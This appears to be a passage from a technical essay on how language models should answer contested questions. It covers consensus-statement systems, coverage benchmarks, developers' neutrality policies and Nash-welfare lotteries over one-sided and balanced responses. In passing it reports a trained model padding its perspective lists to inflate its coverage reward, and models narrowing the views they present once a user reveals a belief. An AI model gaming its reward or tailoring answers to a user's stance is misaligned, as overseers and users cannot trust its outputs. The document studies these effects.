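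Suppose one draft has predicted scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 from three people, and a second has a predicted score of 0.65 from each of them. The first draft has the higher average (0.70 against 0.65), but the second has the higher geometric mean (0.65 against 0.62) and the higher minimum (0.65 against 0.3).

Bakker and colleagues found that the choice of formula did not reliably change either the average agreement or the agreement of the most dissatisfied member. They attribute this to the utilitarian version already taking minority views into account. The drafts may also have been too similar for the formulas to select different ones often, since one model wrote all 16 and had trained on well-written consensus statements. The formula only selects from existing drafts, so a minority's concern has to appear in at least one of them.

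About half the discussions began with members on both sides of the question. In 40.8% of these, everyone at least mildly agreed with a machine-written statement. That is a good result for a few paragraphs of text, but most of the divided groups never reached unanimity.

One of the comparisons comes close to testing a lottery. In groups of four, participants rated the other three members' opinions and three statements by the model. The average rating of the opinions is what a participant would give, on average, to one drawn at random. The statements had a higher average 78% of the time. Participants even rated their favourite statement above their favourite of the opinions 65% of the time. The test is somewhat biased against the lottery, because nobody wrote the opinions to win others over. A true random dictatorship would also give participants their own opinion a quarter of the time.

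Bakker and colleagues then checked whether the statements reflected the people in the group. For some drafts, they withheld one or two members' opinions from the model without telling anyone. Those members rated their agreement with the resulting statements 0.47 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than members whose opinions the model had read. Ratings of quality did not differ reliably. The system was therefore tailoring its statements to particular people. A chatbot answering a stranger about car-free streets cannot do this, because it has to guess what the relevant groups think.

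Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe DeepMind's later system, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. As before, one model drafts statements from the members' opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner. In a new step, the members then write criticisms, which the system uses to produce a revised statement.

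The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Members' views often moved closer together afterwards. The successful statements followed the majority but also incorporated dissenting criticisms. The findings held up in an online citizens' assembly demographically representative of the United Kingdom. Both systems choose among finished drafts, whereas Blair and Larson (2025) search for a single statement token by token.

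### Training a model to cover many views

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to survey the range of views without a special prompt. In the method Fu and colleagues use, the model lists perspectives on a question and then writes a summary for the reader. The reward depends on a reference list of perspectives for each question, which a separate program compares with the model's list. The program pairs two entries only if they are similar enough and each is the other's closest match. It then removes both from further matching, so five rewordings of one view count only once.

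A response earns 1.5 points for covering every reference perspective, and it can earn another 0.3 for keeping its perspectives distinct and up to 0.2 for correct formatting. The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the ones that score above the average of those responses more likely.

This training raised Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 21.0 to 47.2 on a scale from 0 to 100 for how well its responses expressed the reference perspectives. Fu and colleagues estimated these scores with an automated classifier. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 39.2 with explicit instructions to cover many perspectives. The trained model did worse on questions with more reference perspectives, scoring 57.8 with five and 41.2 with ten.

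When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for distinctness, the responses kept getting longer as training went on, because the model padded its lists to raise its coverage. Too much weight on distinctness also lowered performance, and a smaller model's score on questions with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7 when the two rewards had equal weights.

A language model wrote the reference lists, although people later reviewed them. A high score therefore means that the response matches the list, and a camp missing from the list has no effect on training.

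### How many views one response covers

Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people whether the responses represented them. They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions on politics, religion, work, family and other subjects. Participants wrote their own views, voted on each other's statements and rated responses from eight models. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as a viewpoint. A response covered a viewpoint if the group's members rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average for representing their perspective.

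The average response fell far short of the ideal survey, covering 39% of the viewpoints, or 48% when each viewpoint was weighted by the number of people who held it. Even the weighted figure is below the 52% a response would score by satisfying only the largest group on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups may vary more, which would make it harder for a response to reach the threshold.

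Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the total to 69%. Variety across responses can add that much coverage, but a user who asks one model once sees only one of the eight responses.

The eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones haven't clearly solved the problem. On a modified version of the same benchmark, with a language model as the judge, Fu and colleagues measured 44% coverage for GPT-5.4 with explicit instructions and 43% for the Qwen3-8B they trained. These figures are hard to compare with the earlier 39% because the judge changed. Ordinary training may already push models toward broader responses, since *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) reports that a single response from an aligned model can contain what an unaligned model spreads over several.

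*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that models covered fewer perspectives once a user revealed a belief. People with firm opinions may therefore see the fewest perspectives, although they are the most likely to have heard only one side.

The results also depend on what researchers count as a view. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) studied collections of book reviews rather than single responses. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as many personas, its reviews covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised. Majer and colleagues also sorted the reviews into five types by their mix of topics. On average, Gemini's reviews of a book fell into 1.6 of these types, compared with 4.9 for human reviews. Similarly, a survey of car-free streets could mention shops,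 buses and wheelchair users but present every topic from a supporter's angle.

### Developers' rules for contested questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and both favour balance within each response. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the revision removed most of the detailed guidance on style but kept a firmer rule that models should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from a guess about what they would like to hear. Mundada and colleagues measured this failure. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

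A randomly chosen stance doesn't fit this rule, because nobody asked the model to adopt that perspective. A developer could presumably ask for random stances, for instance in a debating app that assigns sides at random. In 2025, OpenAI quoted a related line from the Model Spec, which says that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and added that people could interpret the line in many ways. On the natural reading, an opponent of car-free streets who asks for a speech against them should get one, which is steerable pluralism rather than random choice.

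Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people across deep divides. By default, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral wording and generally not volunteer its own opinions on divisive political issues. Businesses that build products on Claude can adjust these defaults. Anthropic also rejects false balance and wants Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Arguing for a randomly chosen stance would go against Anthropic's defaults too. Both companies' standards apply to each response, so a fair average over many one-sided responses doesn't meet them.

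### Objections and replies

*False balance* means presenting a weakly supported view as if it were a serious rival to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues warn that Overton pluralism can lead to false balance if developers define the range of reasonable answers badly. Measuring coverage can make this worse because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, a system can look more pluralistic just by adding views that hardly anyone supports. Stray and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing issues that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Some participants still complained of false balance, including one who responded to a balanced answer on school vouchers by insisting that the issue did not have two sides.

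Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that models struggle to do this. A response that surveys several views can then mention that few people hold one of them or that the evidence is against it. A lottery doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide which views qualify. If a poorly supported view gets in, it will sometimes fill a whole response, with nothing to show how weak its support is.

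A more ordinary complaint is that compromises are bland. Participants in the study by Stray and colleagues criticized some responses as generic or full of stock talking points, and they praised balanced responses for clarity and concision less often than default ones. One person liked a response from Grok, xAI's model, because it stated its answer immediately. But a response that surveys several views can still argue each one forcefully, as John Stuart Mill wanted when he argued for hearing opposing views in their most persuasive form. The balanced responses also had more enthusiastic readers than the one-sided ones, so any blandness did them little harm. Middle positions and statements of common ground are more exposed to this objection, because they have to leave out whatever either side rejects.

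Some answers are too short to hold several views, but the limit is often less strict than it seems. The balanced response in the study by Stray and colleagues needed only two short paragraphs and a sentence. If a program accepts only the labels "good" and "bad", its developer can often add a third, such as "disputed". If neither a short balanced response nor an extra label is possible, the developer has to choose between always giving the same answer and varying it.

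A response can also lean to one side without seeming to. Poole-Dayan and colleagues give the example of a response on climate policy that stresses economic efficiency and leaves out arguments about justice. The default responses in the study by Stray and colleagues show that such leanings are common. GPT's default responses had an average approval of 0.72 from the liberal side and 0.60 from the conservative side, and those of Claude, Gemini and Llama leaned the same way. If every response is a compromise with the same slant, every user gets that slant, whereas a response chosen by lottery that openly argues for one side is at least easy to recognize as advocacy.

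Developers can look for hidden slant by testing responses on people from each side. The balanced responses passed this test, with an average difference of only 0.01 between the two sides. However, readers can only object to slant they notice, and testing only two sides provides little evidence about a third. Bakker and colleagues also warn that someone may present a statement of common ground as unanimous when a minority still disagrees. A survey of who holds which view is harder to misuse in this way.

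The last objection is that some questions have no acceptable middle. If one person thinks abortion is killing and another thinks banning it violates a basic right, a policy halfway between may seem wrong to both. But a response that surveys the positions doesn't have to propose such a policy. It only has to describe each position in a way its supporters recognize. On all 20 issues, at least one of the responses that Stray and colleagues tested had an approval score above 0.60 from both sides.

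Even a response that surveys both sides can lose approval on these questions. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced response than for one from their own side, and on moving police funding to social services, liberals' was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. Rewording the other side's paragraph would not satisfy a reader who objects to its inclusion. Such a reader would presumably dislike a response devoted entirely to the other side even more, and a lottery would sometimes give them one. Whether the compromise is still better for them than a coin toss depends on how much more they would dislike that response, so the value of t has to be estimated issue by issue.

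## What Nash welfare over lotteries recommends

Nash welfare is zero whenever a group gets nothing, so maximizing it never leads a model to argue for the same side every time. The best lottery may be a mixture of one-sided responses, a single compromise given every time, or a blend of the two. The choice depends on the sizes of the groups and how much each group values the compromise.

### The problem and a test for its solution

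Suppose group i makes up a share wᵢ of the population and gets utility uᵢ(y) from response y. If the model gives response y with probability q(y), the group's expected utility is Uᵢ = Σ q(y)uᵢ(y), summed over the responses. The problem is to find the lottery q that maximizes

Σ wᵢ log Uᵢ = Σ wᵢ log(Σ q(y)uᵢ(y)).

Nash welfare averages over draws inside the logarithm, so it is an ex ante measure. For groups of the same size, equal percentage gains count equally, so raising one group's average from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much as raising another's from 0.4 to 0.8.

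A short calculation shows whether a lottery is optimal. Take a small slice of probability, ε, evenly from the whole lottery and give it to response y. Group i's utility goes from Uᵢ to (1 − ε)Uᵢ + εuᵢ(y), a proportional change of ε(uᵢ(y)/Uᵢ − 1). Weighting these changes by group size and adding them up gives ε(Σ wᵢuᵢ(y)/Uᵢ − 1). If that number is positive, the shift raises Nash welfare and the lottery wasn't optimal. An optimal lottery therefore satisfies

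Σ wᵢuᵢ(y)/Uᵢ ≤ 1 for every response y.

We call the left side the response's score. The average score over the lottery is always 1, because averaging uᵢ(y) over the draws gives Uᵢ. So if no response scores above 1, every response the lottery can draw must score exactly 1. Conversely, any lottery that passes this test maximizes Nash welfare, because Nash welfare is concave, so if no small shift improves a lottery, no large one does either.

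With a 70% majority and t = 0.5, the mixture of 80% A and 20% B fails this test, even though it had the highest Nash welfare of the three policies compared earlier. A scores 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88, while B scores 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, so the mixture chooses B too rarely. With 70% A and 30% B, every response scores exactly 1.

The largest score also limits how far a lottery's Nash welfare can fall below the best possible. In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues call this score proportional fairness and show that if it is α, the best possible Nash welfare is at most α times the lottery's own. For the 80–20 mixture, α is 1.5, so the best possible Nash welfare could be up to 50% higher than the mixture's, but it is only about 3% higher.

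### Solutions for the car-free streets

In the car-free streets example, C is worth t to both groups. A scores p/U₁, B scores (1 − p)/U₂, and C scores t times the sum of the two. The table gives the solutions for p = 0.7, along with the policies that maximize the other two measures.

| t | Highest Nash welfare | Utilities of groups 1 and 2 | Highest utilitarian welfare | Highest egalitarian welfare |
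|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A 70%, B 30% | 0.70 and 0.30 | Always A | A 50%, B 50% |
| 0.6 | A 25%, C 75% | 0.70 and 0.45 | Always A | Always C |
| 0.8 | Always C | 0.80 and 0.80 | Always C | Always C |

At t = 0.4, the best lottery is random dictatorship. C scores 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8, which is below 1, so giving it any probability would lower Nash welfare. At t = 0.6, the best lottery mixes A and C, which both score 1, and leaves out B, which scores 0.3/0.45, or about 0.67. At t = 0.8, the best lottery always picks C, because even A, the majority's favourite, scores only 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88.

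The first threshold is t = 1/2, whatever the sizes of the groups. One A and one B give each group a total of 1, and two Cs give each group 2t. If t is above 1/2, replacing the pair with two Cs benefits both groups, so no sensible lottery uses both A and B. If t is below 1/2, the pair is better for both groups, so no sensible lottery uses C. At exactly 1/2, several lotteries tie. For example, 70% A with 30% B gives the same utilities as 40% A with 60% C.

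The second threshold is the majority's share, max(p, 1 − p). Once t reaches it, the model always gives C. Between the two thresholds, if group 1 is the majority, the model gives C with probability (1 − p)/(1 − t) and A otherwise. The majority's utility stays at 0.70 for every t up to 0.7. As the compromise improves from 0.5 to 0.7, only the minority benefits, and its utility rises from 0.30 to 0.70.

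Utilitarian welfare has one threshold, also at the majority's share. As t crosses it, the model switches from always siding with the majority to always compromising, so a tiny improvement in C raises the minority's utility from 0 to 0.7. Under egalitarian welfare, the model switches from a coin toss to the compromise at t = 1/2. All three measures recommend the compromise every time once t exceeds the majority's share, so they differ only on weaker compromises.

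At t = 0.78, a rough estimate from the approval scores that Stray and colleagues collected, Nash welfare recommends the balanced response every time unless one side has more than 78% of the population. For a 90% majority, it recommends the majority's response about 55% of the time and the balanced one about 45%. This gives the majority a utility of 0.90 and the minority 0.35. The lottery never uses the minority's own response, but the minority still does better than the 0.10 it would get under random dictatorship.

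### More groups and partial compromises

The thresholds generalize to any number of groups, where each group gets 1 from its own favourite response, 0 from the others' favourites, and tᵢ from the compromise. Under random dictatorship, each group's utility equals its share, wᵢ, so the compromise scores Σ wᵢtᵢ/wᵢ = Σ tᵢ. It enters the lottery when this sum exceeds 1. If the model always gives the compromise, group i's favourite scores wᵢ/tᵢ, which is at most 1 when tᵢ is at least wᵢ. Always compromising therefore maximizes Nash welfare exactly when no group would prefer random dictatorship.

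Maximizing Nash welfare over lotteries favours compromise when there are many groups. With ten equal groups, random dictatorship gives each an expected utility of only 0.1, so a compromise worth 0.15 to everyone replaces the lottery entirely. A response that pleases ten groups may be harder to write than one that pleases two, but it only has to be worth more than 0.1 to each group, compared with 0.5 when there are two.

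A compromise can also suit only some of the groups. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) describes a case of this kind with three factions. Suppose 55% of residents want a broad expansion of car-free streets, 20% want an expansion with exemptions, and 25% want no expansion. A response recommending a trial expansion is worth 0.9 to the first two groups and nothing to the third. Nash welfare then recommends giving that response 75% of the time, the combined share of the first two groups, and the argument against expansion the other 25%. If the model can also write a survey of the debate worth 0.85 to all three groups, Nash welfare recommends the survey every time.

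These calculations depend on how much people like the compromise, which rankings don't show. Supporters of the expansion rank A first, C second and B last whether t is 0.4 or 0.8, and opponents rank the three responses in the opposite order. Yet Nash welfare recommends a mixture when t is 0.4 and the compromise when t is 0.8. A developer with only rankings therefore can't tell which policy Nash welfare favours, but ratings would show how much people like the compromise. Ebadian and colleagues study rules that use only rankings and show that their worst-case shortfall in Nash welfare must grow with the logarithm of the number of options.

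### Why no coalition can object

A lottery that maximizes Nash welfare is always in the core. Aziz and colleagues prove this for people who either like or dislike each response, and the same argument works for any utilities that are zero or higher.

Suppose a coalition with a combined share s objects and proposes another lottery, under which group i would have utility Vᵢ. The coalition controls only a fraction s of the probability, so its members would actually get sVᵢ. The objection is valid only if sVᵢ is at least Uᵢ for every member and higher for at least one. Vᵢ/Uᵢ is then at least 1/s for every member and higher for at least one, so the sum of wᵢVᵢ/Uᵢ over the coalition is more than s × 1/s = 1. But every response scores at most 1 against the optimal lottery, so the average score under the proposed lottery is also at most 1. That average is the same sum taken over all groups, and the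 groups outside the coalition can't lower it. The coalition's sum therefore can't exceed 1, so no valid objection exists.

Proportional shares protect minorities, but here they also protect the majority from too much compromise. At p = 0.7 and t = 0.6, a model that always gave C would leave the majority with 0.6. The majority could get 0.7 by devoting its 70% of the probability to A, so it has a valid objection. The optimal lottery gives A 25% of the time, which is just enough to raise the majority to 0.7 and remove the objection.

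Someone might reject utility as the basis for objections. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) defines a procedural core, in which coalitions care about their share of the decision rather than their utility. A lottery that maximizes Nash welfare in utilities can fall outside this core. In the paper's example, all the probability goes to one option, and a single person has a valid objection. Always giving C raises a similar worry, because neither side ever gets the response it would have chosen. Maximizing the product of decision shares avoids such objections. But in the car-free streets example at t = 0.8, both groups would be worse off if the model split its responses between A and B to respect those shares than if it always gave C.

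### A Nash lottery over written statements

The calculations so far assume a short list of responses with known utilities. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2026) build the list and estimate the utilities with language models. In their Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential decisions, each decision is a choice of the next token, and the state is the text so far.

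Each person has their own language model, such as an ordinary model with that person's opinion in its prompt. A separate base model proposes a few tokens at each step, so the possible statements form a tree. A statement's utility to a person is the probability that the person's model would write it, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Blair and Larson give a toy example in which one person wants to "go solar" and another wants to "go nuclear". They use whole phrases in place of tokens and assign the probabilities by hand. The four possible statements all start with "We should".

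| Statement | Utility to the solar supporter | Utility to the nuclear supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Invest in clean energy prioritizing solar | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The diverse portfolio is the best statement for both people, so Nash welfare gives it every time and egalitarian welfare also selects it. The example therefore doesn't show how the two rules differ. Without the diverse portfolio, the Nash lottery would choose nuclear about 69% of the time and solar about 31%, and the best single statement for the worse-off person would be "go nuclear".

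The lottery assigns probabilities to whole statements, but a language model needs probabilities for the next token. Blair and Larson calculate a token's probability by taking the total probability of the statements that continue the text so far with that token and dividing it by the total probability of all the statements that begin with the text so far. In the reduced example, after "We should" the model writes "go nuclear" with probability 0.69 and "invest in clean energy" with probability 0.31. After the second phrase, it always writes "prioritizing solar". Blair and Larson prove that sampling this way reproduces the original lottery exactly, so the model's policy is also in the core.

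They check this on an artificial tree with three choices at each of four steps, which makes 81 statements. For every coalition, a program calculates the largest factor by which the coalition could raise the utility of all its members using only its share of the probability. A factor above 1 means the coalition can block the lottery. Under the Nash lottery, the largest factor stays at 1 however polarized the simulated people are. As polarization grows, coalitions can block a uniform lottery more easily, and the utilitarian policy, which always gives the same statement, becomes highly blockable. The theorem guarantees the Nash result, so that part of the experiment mainly checks the computation.

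The number of possible statements grows exponentially with length. Two choices for each of 50 tokens give more than a quadrillion statements. Blair and Larson propose choosing blocks of several tokens at a time. Two choices for each of five ten-token blocks give only 32 statements. The lottery over those 32 is in the core relative to that list, but the list may omit the best compromise. They prove that the loss of Nash welfare from such omissions has no upper limit, even with two people. The loss is greatest when both people highly value the omitted statements. A recommendation to randomize may therefore mean only that nobody has written a good enough compromise yet. Adding statements to the list never lowers the best achievable Nash welfare.

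A further problem with their measure of utility is that whether the system randomizes can depend on how long the statements are. Suppose a person's model finds each token of a compromise 90% as likely as the corresponding token of the person's favourite statement. If the statements are 50 tokens long, the compromise is worth 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, of the favourite. If the same is true for two people with different favourites, the Nash lottery will toss a coin between the favourites, even if both people would be nearly as happy with the compromise. If the statements are only five tokens long, the compromise is worth 0.59 of each favourite, and the Nash lottery picks it.

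### One statement for the worst-off person

For situations that need a single statement, Blair and Larson switch from Nash to egalitarian welfare. They look for the statement with the highest log-probability under the model of the person who likes it least. Checking every statement is again too slow, so they use two kinds of search. Finite lookahead examines every continuation a few tokens ahead, takes the first token of the best one, and repeats. Beam search keeps several promising drafts and extends each. Choosing the least objectionable token at each step can produce vague text. Looking ahead helps because a sentence may start in a way that one person dislikes and then add a qualification that satisfies them.

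They compared these methods on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to represent the participants. They measured the perplexity of each statement for the person it suited least, where lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the person's model gave the tokens a typical probability of one in four.

| Method | Average worst-case perplexity |
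|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with a prompted model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 |

The least satisfied person's model assigned the typical token a probability of about 35% under beam search and 16% in the best of four drafts. This supports building the compromise in during writing instead of choosing among finished drafts the way DeepMind's systems do. However, beam search selects drafts using the same measure used to judge the results, so it has an advantage over methods that optimize something else. The original Habermas Machine statements also came from a different model, which may explain their poor score.

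It is less clear that people would prefer the beam search statements. In a separate test, 42 people had given their opinions on abortion and rated five statements each. A model's probabilities predicted a person's ratings better when its prompt included more of that person's opinion, but Blair and Larson describe the correlation as still somewhat low. Another test showed that the models respond to the right words. When the prompt mentioned that it was morning, the probabilities changed most where "pancakes" replaced "spaghetti". That distinction is much easier to make than judging whether a paragraph fairly represents someone's view of abortion.

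The single-statement method has no theoretical guarantee. Its searches may miss the best statement, and even a perfect search would not guarantee a result in the core. For example, with a 70% majority and t = 0.6, egalitarian welfare selects C, to which the majority has a valid objection. Blair and Larson suggest treating the output of both methods as material for discussion, not as a binding decision.

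### Where zero utility lies

Multiplying one group's utilities by a constant doesn't change which lottery has the highest Nash welfare. Ebadian and colleagues call this unusual property scale invariance. It makes Nash welfare easier to apply, because nobody has to decide whether one group's satisfaction is worth twice another's. It also prevents a group from gaining influence by claiming to care ten times as much about everything.

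The drawback is that a group that really cares ten times as much gets no extra weight. In the earlier example of blunt and gentle advice, 10% of people found blunt advice very upsetting. If each person's less preferred kind of advice counts as zero, maximizing Nash welfare means giving blunt advice 90% of the time, as random dictatorship does. The 10% would need separate protection, such as a harm floor.

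Adding a constant to the utilities does matter. Suppose a developer adds 1 to every utility in the car-free streets example, so that a response from one's own side is worth 2 and one from the other side is worth 1. With a 70% majority, the recommendations change as follows.

| t before adding 1 | Original recommendation | Recommendation after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A 70%, B 30% | Always A |
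| 0.6 | A 25%, C 75% | A 67%, C 33% |
| 0.8 | Always C | Always C |

The added constant makes the minority look fairly well off even when it never gets its preferred response, so its losses are smaller in percentage terms. As the constant grows, Nash welfare approaches utilitarian welfare. The constant also changes the core. With 30% of the probability, the minority could get 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 from its own response, but always giving A now leaves it with 1, so it has no valid objection.

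The choice of zero point affects how the model should mix responses more than whether it should always give C instead. If C is equally good for both groups and the developer adds the same constant to both groups' utilities, the threshold for always giving C remains t = max(p, 1 − p), provided C's utility stays positive.

In Nash's theory of bargaining, zero is what each side gets if the two fail to agree. For a chatbot, the natural equivalent might be a refusal to answer, or whatever the user would have found elsewhere. Some people would rather get no answer than an argument for the other side, so that argument has negative utility for them. If each group values the other side's argument at −0.25, and C's value t is measured from the same zero, then with a 70% majority, always giving C becomes optimal at t = 0.625 instead of 0.7. A developer who assigns these arguments a utility of zero for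 convenience will therefore randomize too often.

Negative utilities also limit the method, because the logarithm is defined only for positive numbers. If each group is harmed by the other's response as much as it benefits from its own, no mixture of A and B gives both groups a positive expected utility. Blair and Larson avoid this problem by using probabilities, which are never negative, as utilities. A utility of zero then means that a person's model would never write the statement, and no statement can count as harmful.

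### A lottery as the fallback

A lottery can help people reach a compromise without the model ever drawing from it. In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) imagine ten people choosing between the status quo, A, which six of them favour, and a proposal, B, which four favour. Everyone likes an amended proposal, C, almost as much as their favourite. If the majority decides whenever the group fails to agree, the six do better by blocking C, because they then get A. If random dictatorship decides instead, blocking C leaves them with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. If everyone values their favourite at 1, C at 0.9 and the other side's option at 0, blocking C would give the six an expected value of 0.6 instead of 0.9.

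In the voting method Heitzig and Simmons propose, everyone names one option for consensus and one favourite. If all the consensus choices match, that option wins. Otherwise, a lottery picks one of the favourites at random. Heitzig and Simmons call an option a potential consensus if nobody prefers the lottery to it and at least one person prefers it to the lottery. They prove that when a potential consensus exists, the only voting plans no coalition would want to abandon are those leading to options that nobody considers worse than the lottery. Nash welfare recommends always giving C under close to the same condition, that nobody considers C worse than the lottery. But a single holdout triggers the lottery, so the basic method is impractical for large groups.

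Heitzig and colleagues study two methods that also allow partial agreement. The first, the Nash Lottery, asks people to rate the options and maximizes Nash welfare using the ratings. The researchers show that the logarithm is the only function that would give every group power in proportion to its size. The second, MaxParC (short for "maximal partial consensus"), lets people make their support for a compromise conditional on support from others.

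Conditions are useful because people may otherwise take advantage of a compromise. In the earlier example, the three groups of residents have shares of 55%, 20% and 25%. If we ignore the trial expansion and everyone approves the survey of the debate, the conditional utilitarian rule always gives the survey, and each group gets a utility of 0.85. But if the 20% group withdraws its approval, the other two groups still assign their 80% to the survey, and the 20% group gets its favourite response the other 20% of the time. Its utility rises to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 = 0.88. The rule is strategyproof when people either like or dislike each response, but not when they like a compromise a little less than their favourite.

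Under MaxParC, a voter who rates an option 30 counts as approving it if fewer than 30% of voters don't approve it. MaxParC then applies the conditional utilitarian rule to these approvals. If everyone gives the survey a very low rating above zero, each voter approves it only if everyone else does. When the 20% group withdraws, the other approvals lapse, each voter's share goes back to their favourite, and the group's utility falls to 0.20. Heitzig and colleagues prove that, in cases like this one, no coalition can gain by abandoning the full compromise. They conjecture the same for the Nash Lottery.

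Strategic behaviour works differently under the Nash Lottery. With a 70% majority and t = 0.8, honest ratings lead to C every time. If the majority rates C at only 0.5, the lottery becomes 40% A and 60% C, and the majority's true utility rises from 0.80 to 0.88. The minority can respond by rating C at only 0.3, its own share of the population. The majority then has to rate C at 0.7 or higher. Otherwise the two ratings add up to less than 1 and C drops out, leaving the majority with 0.70. (At exactly 0.7 and 0.3, C ties with random dictatorship, and the tie-breaking rule chooses C.) The risk of ending up with random dictatorship discourages both sides from understating C's value too far.

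Such incentives matter when people decide together how a model should respond, for instance on a panel that sets its policy for disputed questions. They are irrelevant to a user who asks a question but has no say in the rules. A developer with good estimates of everyone's utilities doesn't need to induce agreement and can solve the Nash problem directly.

Heitzig and colleagues also simulated almost three million group decisions with various kinds of preferences and voting behaviour. The Nash Lottery settled on a single option in about 11% of cases and MaxParC in about 19%. On a scale from 0 for a voter's least preferred option to 100% for their favourite, average satisfaction was about 61% under both methods, compared with 67% under plurality voting and 57% under random dictatorship. Both methods usually randomized, but the voters could choose only from the options the simulation gave them.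 A language model can write a new response meant to please every group, so good compromises may be more common than in the simulation.

In an online experiment, 616 people voted in groups of five on how to divide money, using both plurality voting and MaxParC, and then chose which method to use. Average earnings were similar, at 36.3 points a round under plurality and 35.5 under MaxParC. About 32% of participants chose MaxParC, fewer than the 45% expected if everyone had acted purely out of self-interest. People who found MaxParC difficult were more likely to choose plurality, but risk-averse people were less likely to, contrary to what Heitzig and colleagues had expected. Participants whose interests usually matched the majority's tended to choose plurality, which lets a majority get its way without compromising.

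## Whether fairness is judged over all responses or in each one

A mixture could maximize Nash welfare in the car-free streets example because Nash welfare is measured ex ante, from each group's expected utility over all possible responses. If a developer instead scores each response for fairness and trains the model to produce high-scoring responses, mixing is no longer necessary.

Let u be the list of the groups' utilities from a response, and let W be a welfare formula, such as the lowest utility or the Nash product. The ex ante measure, W(E[u]), averages each group's utility over responses and then applies W. The ex post measure, E[W(u)], applies W to each response and then averages the results.

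### Why scoring each response removes the need to mix

With q(y) again as the probability of response y, the ex post value of a policy is

E[W(u)] = Σ q(y) W(u(y)).

Each response has a fixed score, W(u(y)), and the policy's value is the average of those scores, weighted by the probability of each response. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so always giving the top-scoring response is at least as good as any mixture. A mixture ties with it only if every response in the mixture has the top score.

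Under W(E[u]), a response has no fixed score, because the value of giving A once more depends on how often the model already gives B. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and the compromise, C, is worth 0.4 to each. Egalitarian welfare then gives these results.

| Policy | Expected utilities | W(E[u]) | E[W(u)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
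| Always C | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The coin toss comes out ahead of C if each group's results are averaged over all responses before fairness is judged, but C comes out ahead if each response is scored for fairness separately. When responses are scored separately, the coin toss is as bad as always siding with group 1, because every response leaves one group with nothing. Yet both groups can expect to do better under the coin toss than under C, so scoring each response separately means choosing a policy that both groups would reject in advance.

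Utilitarian welfare is linear, so W(E[u]) and E[W(u)] are equal. For measures averse to inequality, W(E[u]) is never lower than E[W(u)], by Jensen's inequality. Barak and Talgam-Cohen show that the gap also affects what a strategyproof rule can achieve when choosing where to build a facility. If people live along a line, picking the leftmost or rightmost reported home with equal probability is strategyproof and minimizes the largest expected distance. But no strategyproof rule can guarantee an expected largest distance below 1.5 times the best possible. In spaces with many dimensions, randomizing offers almost no advantage on either measure.

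Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains systems to pursue several goals at once. In that field, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls averaging first "scalarised expected returns" and averaging last "expected scalarised returns". Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, compare the two using three actions that score 9 and 1, 4 and 4, and 1 and 9 on two goals. An even mixture of the first and third actions averages 5 and 5, so its Nash product (the two scores multiplied together) is 25, higher than the 16 for the compromise of 4 and 4. When each outcome is judged separately, the compromise wins because the first and third actions each have a product of 9.

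Kim and colleagues also allow a formula at each level, one to transform each outcome before averaging and one to combine the goals afterward. In the car-free streets example, the first formula could represent people's dislike of risk by taking the square root of each utility. C's 0.4 would then become 0.63, while the coin toss would still give each group 0.5, so C would win even though the averaging comes before the comparison between groups. A developer who worries that people dread a hostile response can therefore include that dread in the utilities and still average first.

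Users can still get different responses when each response is scored for fairness. Park and colleagues prove that, in their model, one response is optimal for any given information about the user, but the system can ask questions and vary its response with the answers rather than at random. More aversion to inequality doesn't always produce more variety, because beyond some point the best system may ask fewer questions.

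### How harsh a per-response Nash score can be

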